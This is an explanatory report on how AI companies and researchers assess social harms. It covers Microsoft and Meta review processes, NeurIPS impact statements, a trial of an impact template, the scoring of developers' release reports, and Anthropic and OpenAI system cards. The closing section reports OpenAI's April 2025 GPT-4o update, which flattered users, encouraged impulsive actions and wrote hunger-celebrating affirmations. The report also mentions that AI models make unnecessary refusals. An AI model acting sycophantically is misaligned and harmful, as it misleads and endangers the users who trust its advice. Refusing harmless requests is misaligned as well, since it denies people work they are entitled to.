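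In another case, testers found that the image generator MAI-Image-1 sometimes added children to a picture when the request only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". Microsoft made its safety filter stricter before release and accepted that it would block more harmless images. The finding led to a specific change, although the harm was a familiar one that any image company would test for.

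Outsiders can check some of this by asking Copilot Cowork to rate a colleague and seeing whether it refuses, and by reading the documentation Microsoft publishes for customers. Microsoft has also gained certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for products including GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Certification gives some assurance that a management process exists, but it doesn't show that the process reached the right decision about a given product. The 2022 Standard doesn't require teams to publish their impact assessments, so a nurses' union would have less information than it would under Canada's rules.

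More problems come to light after release. In 2025, Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions and opened full AI safety or security cases on more than 600. It classed 13% of cases as harm from AI. Many of the others were security flaws, such as information leaks, or reports that Microsoft decided were not vulnerabilities. The channel was built for security researchers, so people such as rejected job applicants are unlikely to use it.

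### Meta's automated reviews

Ten reviews every working day put pressure on any central office, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has turned to automation. In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Until then, risk reviewers had to approve an update before it could reach users. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements.

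Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, which it audited, and would still use human expertise for novel and complex issues. But NPR's documents showed that the company was considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation and had told staff that technology could now do much of the routine work.

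Meta's defence has some merit. Most product updates are minor, and reviewing changes such as new button colours leaves less time to review a chatbot aimed at teenagers. Software also applies the same rule to every team. But someone has to decide which updates are low-risk, and the software relies on the product team's answers to a questionnaire. If the team doesn't realise that a new feature could help a stalker, its answers won't mention stalking, and the instant decision may not mention it either.

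Microsoft has automated part of its process too. Employees answer "a small set of fact-based questions", and a tool directs them to the requirements for their product's level of risk. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to check this sorting, and experts still advise on the cases. The process differs from Meta's plan in degree, but at both companies the people who want to launch a product supply the answers that determine how closely others review it.

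### Whether insiders should judge their own products

Under Microsoft's 2022 process, the team that builds a system also lists its possible harms, decides whether a trigger applies and sets many of the limits for its own tests. A team that has spent a year on the CV assistant wants to release it, and its reviewers may work in another department but have the same employer. This can weaken the assessment even if nobody lies. For example, the team can describe a harm as "some applicants may experience reduced visibility", and a busy reviewer will probably move on to the next row.

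The usual argument for having insiders do the assessment is that only they know about a product early enough. Microsoft's teams complete the assessment before development starts, when changes are still easy to make. An outside auditor can't comment on a product that the company hasn't announced, and by the time one gets access, customers may have signed contracts. Insiders also know things that don't appear in any document, such as which shortcut an engineer took to meet a deadline.

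Microsoft's experience with speech recognition supports both sides. In March 2020, an academic study reported that the industry's systems made more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft then concluded that its own pre-release tests had not reflected how differently people speak, and it hired a sociolinguist. The outside researchers found a harm that Microsoft had missed, apparently through lack of knowledge rather than bad faith, but people were already using the products by then.

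Some outsiders now get access earlier. Microsoft says that over the past year it worked with ten firms on general AI risks and testing, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. These arrangements show that a company can give outsiders access before a launch when it wants to. However, Microsoft chooses whom to invite, and weapons experts are unlikely to notice that a hiring tool misreads nursing diplomas.

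Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Maturity Model*, describe companies' AI principles as "a form of self-regulation" adopted while governments were still preparing rules. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed or consulted about 90 specialists and practitioners, and concluded that most organisations were still at a low level of maturity. Microsoft's programme has grown a great deal since then, but it still has a conflict of interest because it answers to the company that profits from the launch.

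The need to learn about possible harms early is a good reason to let insiders write the first assessment. It is a much weaker reason to let them set their own pass marks, since someone outside the product team could do that just as early. It doesn't justify keeping the assessment private after launch, when the product is no longer secret. Microsoft could remove trade secrets and publish the rest, including the limits each team chose and its results. Applicants and their unions could then see what gap the makers of a CV assistant had considered too large, such as 3 percentage points or 5.

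## A trial of an impact template with industry researchers

On Microsoft's form, a product team states who will use its system and for what. Researchers often can't say this, because they publish a method, such as a better way of matching documents, before anyone has decided which products will use it. Even so, in 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad effects on society.

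For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues gathered the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. The conference allowed authors to opt out, and they effectively did so for about 10% of all papers and a quarter of theoretical ones. Words for positive effects outnumbered words for negative ones. Some authors investigated ethical issues thoroughly, but they had little incentive to.

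NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement a year later and added a checklist that included a question on whether authors had discussed negative societal impacts. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), who chaired the 2021 programme, explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, and the chairs would not reject a paper just for answering "no". Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that only 32.9% of that year's papers discussed societal impact. Of the 231 statements they analysed, 26 proposed a way to reduce a harm and five described one already put into practice.

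NeurIPS still requires the checklist but not the separate section, according to its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026). The current guidance, reproduced in *Rollout Cards* (2026), tells authors who answer "no" to explain why. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, explains only that the introduction mentions benefits and that the authors "did not address any negative societal impacts". *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises NeurIPS for burying the question in a long checklist that doesn't reach a paper's readers and makes ethics look like bureaucracy.

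### Why researchers don't assess harm

Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, one of the 2021 chairs, later worked with Deng and Barocas on *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2025). In the summer of 2023, they interviewed 25 computing researchers from 12 technology companies. Two of the 25 had since moved to universities. The interviews revealed four obstacles that researchers face.

One difficulty was the researchers' unclear relationship with product teams. Many thought their work affected society only through products, and one who made graphics software faster therefore saw no need to consider its social effects. But even those who worked closely with product teams often didn't know how their research would be used. A researcher working on accessible mobile apps blamed non-disclosure agreements between teams at the same company. Several participants concluded that product teams should be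 responsible for assessing harm. But product teams can do this only if they know a method's limitations, and they may adopt the method before learning them. One product team had already built some models for describing images into new features by the time a researcher published the models' limitations.

Companies also rewarded speed and enthusiasm. A junior researcher developing a face-swapping algorithm worried about misuse, especially by users under 18, but said nothing for fear of being a "buzz killer" when the manager was excited. Another researcher's team was uncomfortable releasing a computer vision algorithm that treated gender as binary, but felt pressure from the product manager to get it out quickly.

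The third obstacle was that participants were unsure what societal impact means. All but two confused it with research integrity or the welfare of people who take part in studies. When asked about assessing negative impacts, one described protecting study participants' privacy. A team that removes the names from the old CVs it uses to train a ranking model may protect the nurses in its data, but it still hasn't considered the nurses whom the model will reject. Other participants thought only of malicious use. A computational biologist could imagine people making bioweapons and expected the government to notice them, then thought of possible accidental misuses while working through the template.

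Finally, researchers had little support. One team scheduled formal sessions to brainstorm the benefits of its research but left the harms to "spontaneous conversations". Sixteen of the 25 researchers said they began considering a paper's impact statement only close to the deadline, when the experiments are usually finished and the method is hard to change.

Deng and colleagues recruited the researchers through personal contacts, mailing lists and referrals, and most were in the United States. Several worked on responsible AI or accessibility, so they had probably thought about harm more than most of their colleagues. The misconceptions may well be at least as common among other researchers.

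### Seven versions and ten design considerations

The same 25 researchers helped design a template for assessing the impact of research, along with 16 experts who had developed or reviewed impact assessments or worked on responsible computing. The first version drew on Microsoft's template, Canada's questionnaire and several others. Each researcher went through the latest version at the time with one of their own papers in mind, and Deng and colleagues revised the template as the sessions went on. The third version, for example, added a sentence explaining that harm to society differs from harm to study participants.

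The seventh version is the *Societal Impact Assessment* template. The sessions also produced ten design considerations, which the template meets to varying degrees:

| Design consideration | What version 7 does |
|---|---|
| Help researchers consider different kinds of impact | Provides examples, guiding questions and lists of possible stakeholders |
| Let people think in any order | Leaves the three parts on impact unnumbered |
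| Support repeated use during a project | Asks researchers to return to their answers and record difficulties |
| Cover concerns specific to each field | Does not do this sufficiently |
| Show researchers what they gain | Opens with a video on why the template is useful |
| Suggest realistic responses to harm | Helps researchers rank risks and plan mitigations |
| Be honest about the limits of assessment | Presents the answers as a starting point |
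| Explain who will read the answers and what will follow | Mostly leaves this to the company |
| Help teams learn from each other | Leaves this to the company |
| Fit the company's existing tools | Mostly leaves this to the company |

The last three strongly affect whether people take the form seriously. One expert reported a "drastic improvement" in assessments after researchers at their organisation learned that managers and some executives would read them. But the junior researcher with the face-swapping algorithm kept quiet because of a manager. Telling researchers that their assessments will be read could make them put in more effort but also make them less candid, unless the reader has no stake in the project.

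### What the template asks

The template has 16 questions in four sections. Suppose a researcher is developing the method that will rank applicants in the CV assistant. In the first section, she describes the project in language that a product or compliance team can understand. She also lists what she plans to release, such as a paper, data or code, and says whether it will be public. Publishing the code would let any employer use the method, including ones her company would refuse as customers. The second section covers intended uses and any connection to the company's products.

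The third section is about stakeholders, intended benefits and potential harms. The stakeholders range from individuals and marginalised groups to industries and governments. Before considering harms, the researcher writes down the limitations of her work, because a limitation that users don't know about can lead to misuse. She then considers three ways in which harm could arise:

- intended use, when people use the research as planned
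- misuse, when people accidentally use it in a way she did not intend
- abuse, when someone uses it with malicious intent

This split addresses the habit of thinking only about malicious users. It also includes harms from a system that works as intended, which AHA!'s grid of errors leaves out.

In the fourth section, the researcher considers how serious each risk is by its likelihood, magnitude, concentration (how far it falls on particular people) and time horizon. Her answers might look like this:

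| How harm arises | Possible harm | Likelihood | Magnitude | Concentration | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Recruiters lose the skill of reading CVs | High | Moderate | Spread across many hospitals | Years |
| Misuse | A hospital uses the ranking to choose whom to make redundant | Moderate | High | A few staff at each hospital | Months |
| Abuse | An employer screens out union members | Low | High | Union members | Immediate |

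The template has no formula for combining these judgements. The researcher decides which risks are high priority, so two people could fill in the same table and reach different conclusions. Still, the last two columns record things that a single score for likelihood and severity would hide, including slow harms that a team with a deadline is likely to put off addressing.

The researcher then plans mitigations for the high-priority risks. If she can't carry one out herself, she writes down how she will encourage others to do it. For example, she might ask the product team to bar customers from using the ranking for redundancies, though the team can ignore the request.

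Deng and colleagues also completed the template for their own study and identified two risks. Researchers might fill in the template and wrongly believe they had found every harm, and companies might use it to look responsible without changing anything.

### The one-week trial

To test the seventh version, Deng and colleagues recruited research interns, mostly PhD students, at one large American technology company. They would have preferred full-time researchers, but some feared rivals would copy their unpublished ideas, and others were reluctant to commit the time. Seventeen interns signed up and 15 finished. Each had a week to complete the template for a current project, then filled out a survey and gave an interview.

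The interns spent an average of about 81 minutes on the template, with times ranging from 25 minutes to two and a half hours. Eleven went back to their answers at least once. The interns' responses averaged about 800 words, nearly five times the average for the 2020 NeurIPS statements, although the template also asks about the project's background and benefits.

| What the interns rated | Average, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) |
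|---|---|
| Helped identify people the research could affect | 4.40 |
| Would help draft an impact statement for a paper | 4.40 |
| Would recommend it to other researchers | 4.27 |
| Helped identify negative impacts | 4.07 |
| Added value to the research process | 4.07 |
| Helped prepare mitigations | 3.67 |
| Would use it again | 3.53 |
| Helped overcome practical challenges to assessing impact | 3.47 |

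Eleven of the 15 participants agreed that the template added value to their research. One intern had assumed that assistive technology for blind people could have no negative impact, then found unintended consequences and planned to change the system's design. This is the best evidence that the template can affect research, though the study ended before anyone could see whether the intern made the change.

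All 15 would recommend the template to others, but only seven agreed that they would use it again. Some found it too long. One said they would complete it if their team were going to discuss it in a meeting, but perhaps not voluntarily on top of other work. The template also suited some fields poorly. An intern working on reinforcement learning theory finished in 25 minutes with 147 words and said most of the questions on impact didn't apply. Similarly, a quarter of theory papers had opted out at NeurIPS.

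The ratings are weak evidence that the template helps researchers find harms. The interns judged their own progress, and people who have just spent over an hour on a form may want to think they learned something. With only 15 ratings, the average of 4.07 could easily have been half a point higher or lower in another group. The trial also had no comparison group, so asking the interns to think about harm for an hour without the template might have worked as well. The Farsight study did compare its tool with a guidance document.

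Deng and colleagues chose not to analyse what the interns wrote, to protect their unpublished projects. That was fair to the interns, but it means nobody knows whether they identified serious harms or familiar ones such as bias and privacy. Independent specialists could have rated the answers under a confidentiality agreement without publishing them. Deng and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem in a further test by comparing the published impact statements of researchers who did and did not use the template.

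The trial tested only some of the four obstacles. A form can define societal impact and provide support, and the results suggest that the interns found both useful. But it can't make a product manager wait or identify which product will use a researcher's work. Some interns said they hadn't faced any practical challenges, but full-time researchers with quarterly goals probably would.

### Whether unwilling researchers would use it, and whether research would change

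The study won an honourable mention at a 2025 conference on cooperative work, according to its Microsoft Research page. By December 2026, nobody appears to have published a second trial of the template or a report of a company adopting it.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Deng co-wrote, is the nearest follow-up and is about people who wouldn't volunteer for such a trial. The researchers observed meetings at a technology organisation and interviewed its staff. The data scientists largely ignored the assessment templates that the governance team had prepared. One developer would use them only if the organisation made them compulsory. Another team completed them after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. The study covered a single organisation, but it suggests that the interns' ratings would be a poor guide to how a whole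 company would respond.

Nahar and colleagues tried to interest such people with short stories, generated by a language model, about surprising and severe harms from their own systems. In one story, maintenance software gives low priority to a lift that only one disabled employee uses, and he gets trapped in it. Among 29 practitioners, those who saw these stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary ones, and added five times as many new categories of harm. This study did have a comparison group, and most participants had no special interest in responsible AI. But shocking stories may draw attention away from small harms that add up, such as one lost interview in every 200 applications.

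Even researchers who acknowledge a harm may leave their method alone. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed papers that reviewers at another large AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, had flagged for ethical concerns. They compared 446 rejected or withdrawn papers with later versions:

| Change after the ethics flag | Papers | Share |
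|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change in wording or discussion | 153 | 34% |
| A change in methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper was rejected. The 17% may understate the flags' effect, because the comparison leaves out projects that authors abandoned. Some flags may also have been mistaken, in which case the authors were right not to change anything.

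These flags come after most of the work is done, so they don't show what would happen if researchers considered harms at the start. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before the full paper, while researchers can still change how they collect data and design experiments. The template could serve that purpose, and four of the 15 interns used it while brainstorming. To find out whether it changed their research, someone would have to compare those early plans with the papers they published.

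## What AI developers report about social impacts when they release a model

Few companies that sell AI products train their own language model. The maker of the CV assistant would probably license one from a company such as OpenAI or Google, or download an open one. Before choosing, it could read what the developer published at release, usually a technical report or a "system card". A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards and can run to 200 pages.

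A form like Microsoft's is little help to the developer of a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) sets out what such a developer could test instead. Thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government took part in two workshops for the paper, one to list the possible impacts and one to discuss how to evaluate them.

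### What a developer can test before anyone chooses a use

The guide separates a "base system", which has no predetermined application, from the people and society around it. A developer can have a base system write thousands of sentences about nurses and count how many describe a woman, but can't tell from that count whether fewer men get nursing jobs.

The guide groups impacts on society under five headings: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Some subjects, such as privacy, concern both the model and society. A developer can test whether a model repeats personal details from its training data, but would have to study users to learn whether people feel they have lost their privacy.

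For the base system, the guide has seven categories. The measures below are examples.

| Category | What it covers | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of groups | How often the model links a job or trait with one group |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Hate speech, threats, sexual or violent material, and content that offends in some cultures | Share of outputs that a toxicity classifier or human reviewers flag |
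| Disparate performance | Worse results for some groups or languages | Accuracy in the worst-served language divided by accuracy in the best-served one |
| Privacy and data protection | Leaks of personal or protected information | How often the model reproduces private text from its training data |
| Financial costs | Money spent on computing, equipment and staff | Total cost of training and running the model |
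| Environmental costs | Energy, emissions and other resources | Tonnes of carbon dioxide from training |
| Data and content moderation labour | Conditions of the people who label data and review harmful content | Workers' pay compared with a local living wage |

The last three rows concern how a model is made and run, so they can involve harm even if its output is faultless. They also depend on facts that only the developer or its suppliers know. Suppose that training a model takes 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. Training would emit 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, but 50 tonnes on a grid that emits 0.05 kg. An outsider who knew the energy use but not the location could therefore misjudge the emissions by a factor of eight.

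Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other measures are weak. A stereotype test can flag a neutral statement of fact, such as one that says lactose intolerance is common in a certain population. No standard of offensive content holds across cultures, and reading hateful output all day can harm reviewers. Their guide covers only harms already documented or that follow directly from current methods, and it leaves out existential risk.

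### How researchers scored 186 release reports

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the seven categories to check what developers publish. It covers the material that came with 186 model releases from more than 50 developers, up to autumn 2025. It also covers 248 sources from after release, such as academic papers and public leaderboards. Of the later sources, outsiders produced 211 and developers produced 17. In the other 20, a developer tested its own model alongside other companies' models.

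Annotators gave each release report a score from 0 to 3 in every category:

- **0:** nothing, or only a general reference to the subject.
- **1:** a vague mention, such as "we check for bias".
- **2:** a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little about the method.
- **3:** enough detail about the method and its limits for a reader to make sense of the result.

The scoring rules were looser for environmental impact and financial cost. A report scored 1 if it gave technical details from which someone could estimate either one, such as the type of chip and the training time. Some developers therefore got a point for environmental reporting without mentioning the environment.

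Sixteen volunteers did the scoring, and a second person independently repeated part of it. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement that the AIAAIC volunteers used, was 0.83 for later sources but only 0.75 for release reports. But so many scores were 0 that the main result doesn't depend on fine distinctions. The third column gives the average score for the 155 of the 186 reports that companies published.

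| Category | Release reports that scored 0 | Average for companies' release reports (0–3) | Outside results in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | 67% | 0.76 | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 0.70 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.30 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.51 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0.13 | 0 |

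Even in the best-covered category, half the reports contained nothing specific. Across all seven categories, Google averaged 1.30 and Meta 1.18, while OpenAI averaged 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and xAI 0. For environmental costs, Meta averaged 2.75, close to the maximum, and Anthropic averaged 0.

### Whether reporting has declined

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined over time, particularly on environmental costs and bias. Combining their quarterly averages by year gives these figures:

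| Year of release | Releases | Environmental costs | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

The fall in environmental reporting is large, although the 2022 average comes from only 17 releases. The evidence that reporting on bias has fallen is weaker, because its average hardly changed between 2024 and 2025 and reached 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the highest since early 2023.

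New developers that publish little can also lower the average, even if no company cuts back, so the researchers followed individual companies from one release to the next. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but its most recent release in the study mentioned them only vaguely. Google's and Anthropic's reports showed similar declines.

Developers publish some results only after release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results about a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came between six and eighteen months after release. These later reports tended to be more thorough, but a company that had already built its CV assistant on one of these models would have had to choose the model without them.

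### What outside evaluators add

In the study's main comparison, developers averaged 0.77 for detail and outsiders averaged 2.64. The gap is real, but these averages overstate it because a release report scores 0 for every category it omits, while an outside paper is scored only on what it tested. A university study of bias, for example, doesn't receive a 0 for ignoring electricity use, so the outsiders' average contains few zeros.

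The 0.77 also includes results that developers published after launch. Based on the study's category averages, release reports alone averaged about 0.56. Without the zeros, they averaged about 1.7, still almost a full point below outsiders. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the study included outside papers only if they had passed peer review, and reviewers usually insist on a description of the method.

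Outside evaluators also concentrate on what they can access. About half of their results concern sensitive content, which anyone who can prompt a model can test. Most of the models they test are American, followed by Chinese ones, so a hospital using a model from a smaller country might find that no one has published much about it.

No outside source in the dataset evaluated the labour behind a model, because outsiders seldom know how many people labelled the data, in which countries or for what pay. The dataset also has no outside results on the environmental impact of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's own reports scored 0 in this category, so a buyer could not have used either source to compare its emissions with Meta's.

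### Why developers leave things out

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, seven of them at companies or non-profits that do this work. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same employee said bias got reasonable attention but was not a priority, and that the company played it down because of the political climate.

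Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing so as not to look bad. A university researcher said firms do focus on toxic output because they already manage it as a reputational risk. An insulting chatbot can make the news within hours, while a model that performs slightly worse for some groups probably won't.

Some gaps in reporting are hard for developers to fill. Interviewees described a shortage of staff and a lack of good tests, and said that designing new tests takes a very long time. Some cloud providers won't reveal even the postcode of the data centre where a model was trained, which makes emissions hard to calculate. This explanation applies less to large companies that own their data centres, and higher scores in earlier years show that developers can report on energy when they want to.

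The interviews suggest motives but can't show how common they are, because the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts. Under the interview guide, interviewers were also to show participants the study's charts before asking for explanations. Someone who has just seen a chart of falling scores will naturally look for a reason, so the answers don't independently confirm the trend.

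### What a zero does and doesn't mean

A score of 0 means that a release report contained nothing specific about a category. Readers can't tell whether the developer ran no test or ran one and kept the result private. The comment about companies not wanting to look bad suggests that some have figures they don't publish. No developer disclosed in its report that it had not run a test. Such a disclosure would have let buyers know that they needed to run their own.

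The researchers scored how fully a report described an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was sound or the model was safe. A developer could therefore score 3 with a careful account of a poor test. Reuel and colleagues warn that drawing attention to the gaps could encourage this kind of superficial compliance.

The study also leaves out effects that depend on deployment, because it was designed to cover only the base-system half of the guide. Even if a model got full marks in all seven categories, the CV assistant's maker would still have to test how recruiters use the summaries.

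The researchers disclose that some of them had worked on models or evaluations in the sample. Solaiman advised on the study that applied her own categories. The researchers scored every report by the same rules and published the scores so others can check them.

### Anthropic's framework for weighing harms

A release report shows what a developer chose to publish, while an internal framework can show how it decides what matters. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) describes one that covers harms from fraud to biological threats, alongside a separate policy for catastrophic risks. It sorts impacts into five kinds:

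- **Physical:** effects on bodily health.
- **Psychological:** effects on mental health and thinking.
- **Economic:** effects on money and property.
- **Societal:** effects on communities, institutions and shared systems.
- **Individual autonomy:** effects on people's decisions and freedoms.

For each kind, staff consider how likely a harm is, its scale, whom it affects and how long it lasts. They also consider what causes it, how much the technology contributes and how feasible it is to reduce. If a customer used Claude, Anthropic's model, to screen CVs, staff considering scale should notice small losses that add up, such as older applicants missing out on interviews. They would also ask whether recruiters had already been turning these applicants away, to judge how much the technology contributes.

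The framework has no formula for combining the answers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* calls it a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system. Staff can therefore use their judgement, but unlike with Canada's score, outsiders cannot work out what a given set of answers should lead to.

Anthropic gives two examples of decisions that the framework informed. The first concerned computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate software on a screen. Staff considered which programs Claude might operate and identified dangers such as fraud through banking software and phishing through messaging tools. The company then set stricter thresholds for taking action against misuse. It also adopted "hierarchical summarisation", in which software condenses many interactions into summaries so that staff can spot patterns of abuse without reading every conversation.

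Developers also decide how readily a model should refuse requests. A model trained to be helpful may give out dangerous information, while one trained to be cautious may refuse harmless requests. Anthropic encouraged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, to give safe and helpful answers to ambiguous prompts, and it reports 45% fewer unnecessary refusals.

Both examples involve a change to a product, and most of the methods in earlier sections have no documented example of one. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the 45%, or what it would have done without the framework. Both examples concern how people use Claude and how it responds to them. Neither shows Anthropic measuring an effect on an institution or a community, although societal impact is one of the five kinds of impact in its framework.

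### One system card against the seven categories

The study's data end in 2025, so a newer card helps check whether the gaps remain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. In the table, "absent" means the card's contents list has no heading for the subject, though a passage under another heading may still mention it.

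| Category | Result | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | Measured | A standard test of stereotyping in answers to questions, and a test of political even-handedness |
| Sensitive content | Measured | Tests with harmful requests, and on child safety, self-harm and eating disorders |
| Disparate performance | Partly measured | Two multilingual benchmarks, but no heading for differences between other groups |
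| Privacy | Mentioned | A description of how Anthropic collects web data, but no heading for tests of leaks from training data |
| Financial costs | Mentioned | A comparison of cost per task with an earlier model, but no heading for the cost of training |
| Environmental costs | Absent | No heading for energy, emissions or water |
| Data and moderation labour | Mentioned | A paragraph on fair pay and safe workplaces for crowd workers |

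The card fits the pattern in the study, with tests of the model's output but little about what it took to build the model. A topic can also count as "mentioned" with little detail. For example, the paragraph on crowd workers commits Anthropic to platforms that share its belief in fair pay, but gives no wages, countries or number of workers. Such a general statement would probably score 0 under the study's scoring guide. The cost per task wouldn't count either if it reflects customer prices, which the guide excludes for developers.

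The stereotyping test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Each question is about two people from different groups, sometimes without enough information to answer, and the test measures whether the model's choices follow a stereotype. The CV assistant's maker could use the results to spot a problem, but answering these questions is very different from ranking nurses, so a good score wouldn't replace swapping names on real CVs.

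In tests on sensitive content, the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. It handled such requests better in Anthropic's own chat application, which adds safety instructions to every conversation. A company that builds its own product on the model writes its own instructions, so it may not get the same improvement.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The model's card has about seven pages on bias and election integrity, 49 on whether the model behaves as its makers intend, 31 on catastrophic risks, and 27 on the model's own welfare, though page counts are a crude guide to effort. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card also puts catastrophic risks and cybersecurity ahead of the section on harmful content.

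OpenAI's recent system cards have similar priorities. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has nine chapters before its assessment of the most severe dangers. Those chapters include tests on health, factual errors and attempts to deceive users, but none of their headings mentions bias, privacy or the environment. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological, cyber and self-improvement risks directly after short sections on training and on use inside the company.

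### Why severe risks come first

Developers mainly argue that some harms are too large to learn about after launch. Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections before releasing the model. Anthropic argues more generally that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, so more powerful models need stronger ones.

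Regulation also gives developers a reason to report on severe risks. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a compliance framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and for other regulations. According to the system card, this framework covers "systemic risk", which includes severe dangers from the most capable models. One interviewee said that companies report what regulation forces them to report. If so, the sections on these risks should be the longest.

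Reuel and colleagues argue that leaving out social impacts leads people to underestimate the risks of deployment. A model can do well on capability tests and still spread stereotypes, leak private information or cause hidden harm to workers and the environment. The extent of these harms depends partly on the developer's choices, so buyers and regulators need figures for each model to compare them.

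Both sides have a point, and the study's scores don't resolve the disagreement. The study excludes joint safety evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute because they cover subjects outside its seven categories, such as biological weapons. A developer could therefore do excellent work on preventing a cyberattack on hospitals, a societal harm by any definition, and still score 0 in all seven categories.

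Prioritizing severe risks can justify assigning the best testers to biological weapons and a smaller team to stereotyping. But it doesn't explain why a company that knows how much electricity it used to train a model omits the figure from a 200-page document with some 40 pages of capability results. Publishing that figure, or the pay of the people who labelled the data, would take almost no resources away from testing for weapons risks.

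Ranking by severity also works only for harms that a developer has thought of and judged correctly. A harm that seems minor, or that nobody tests for, can reach many people within days, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

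## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, a harm that launch checks missed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company wanted ChatGPT's personality to feel more intuitive, but the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when honest advice would have served them better. OpenAI started withdrawing it on 28 April and published two accounts of the mistake.

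### From announcement to rollback

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality", but many users complained straight away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for them, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

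OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong with the update. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

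The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed and candid. In it, the company acknowledged that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### What the launch checks found

OpenAI had put the update through several checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
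|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | What the model was like to talk to | Some felt it was slightly "off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No separate result published, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the finalists were among the top scorers |
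| A/B test, which compares versions on real users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | The small group who tried it liked it |

A bad result on the safety evaluations could block a launch, but these tests mainly covered deliberate misuse, and a sycophantic answer can hurt someone who asks a sincere question. OpenAI was also developing tests for false statements and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a release.

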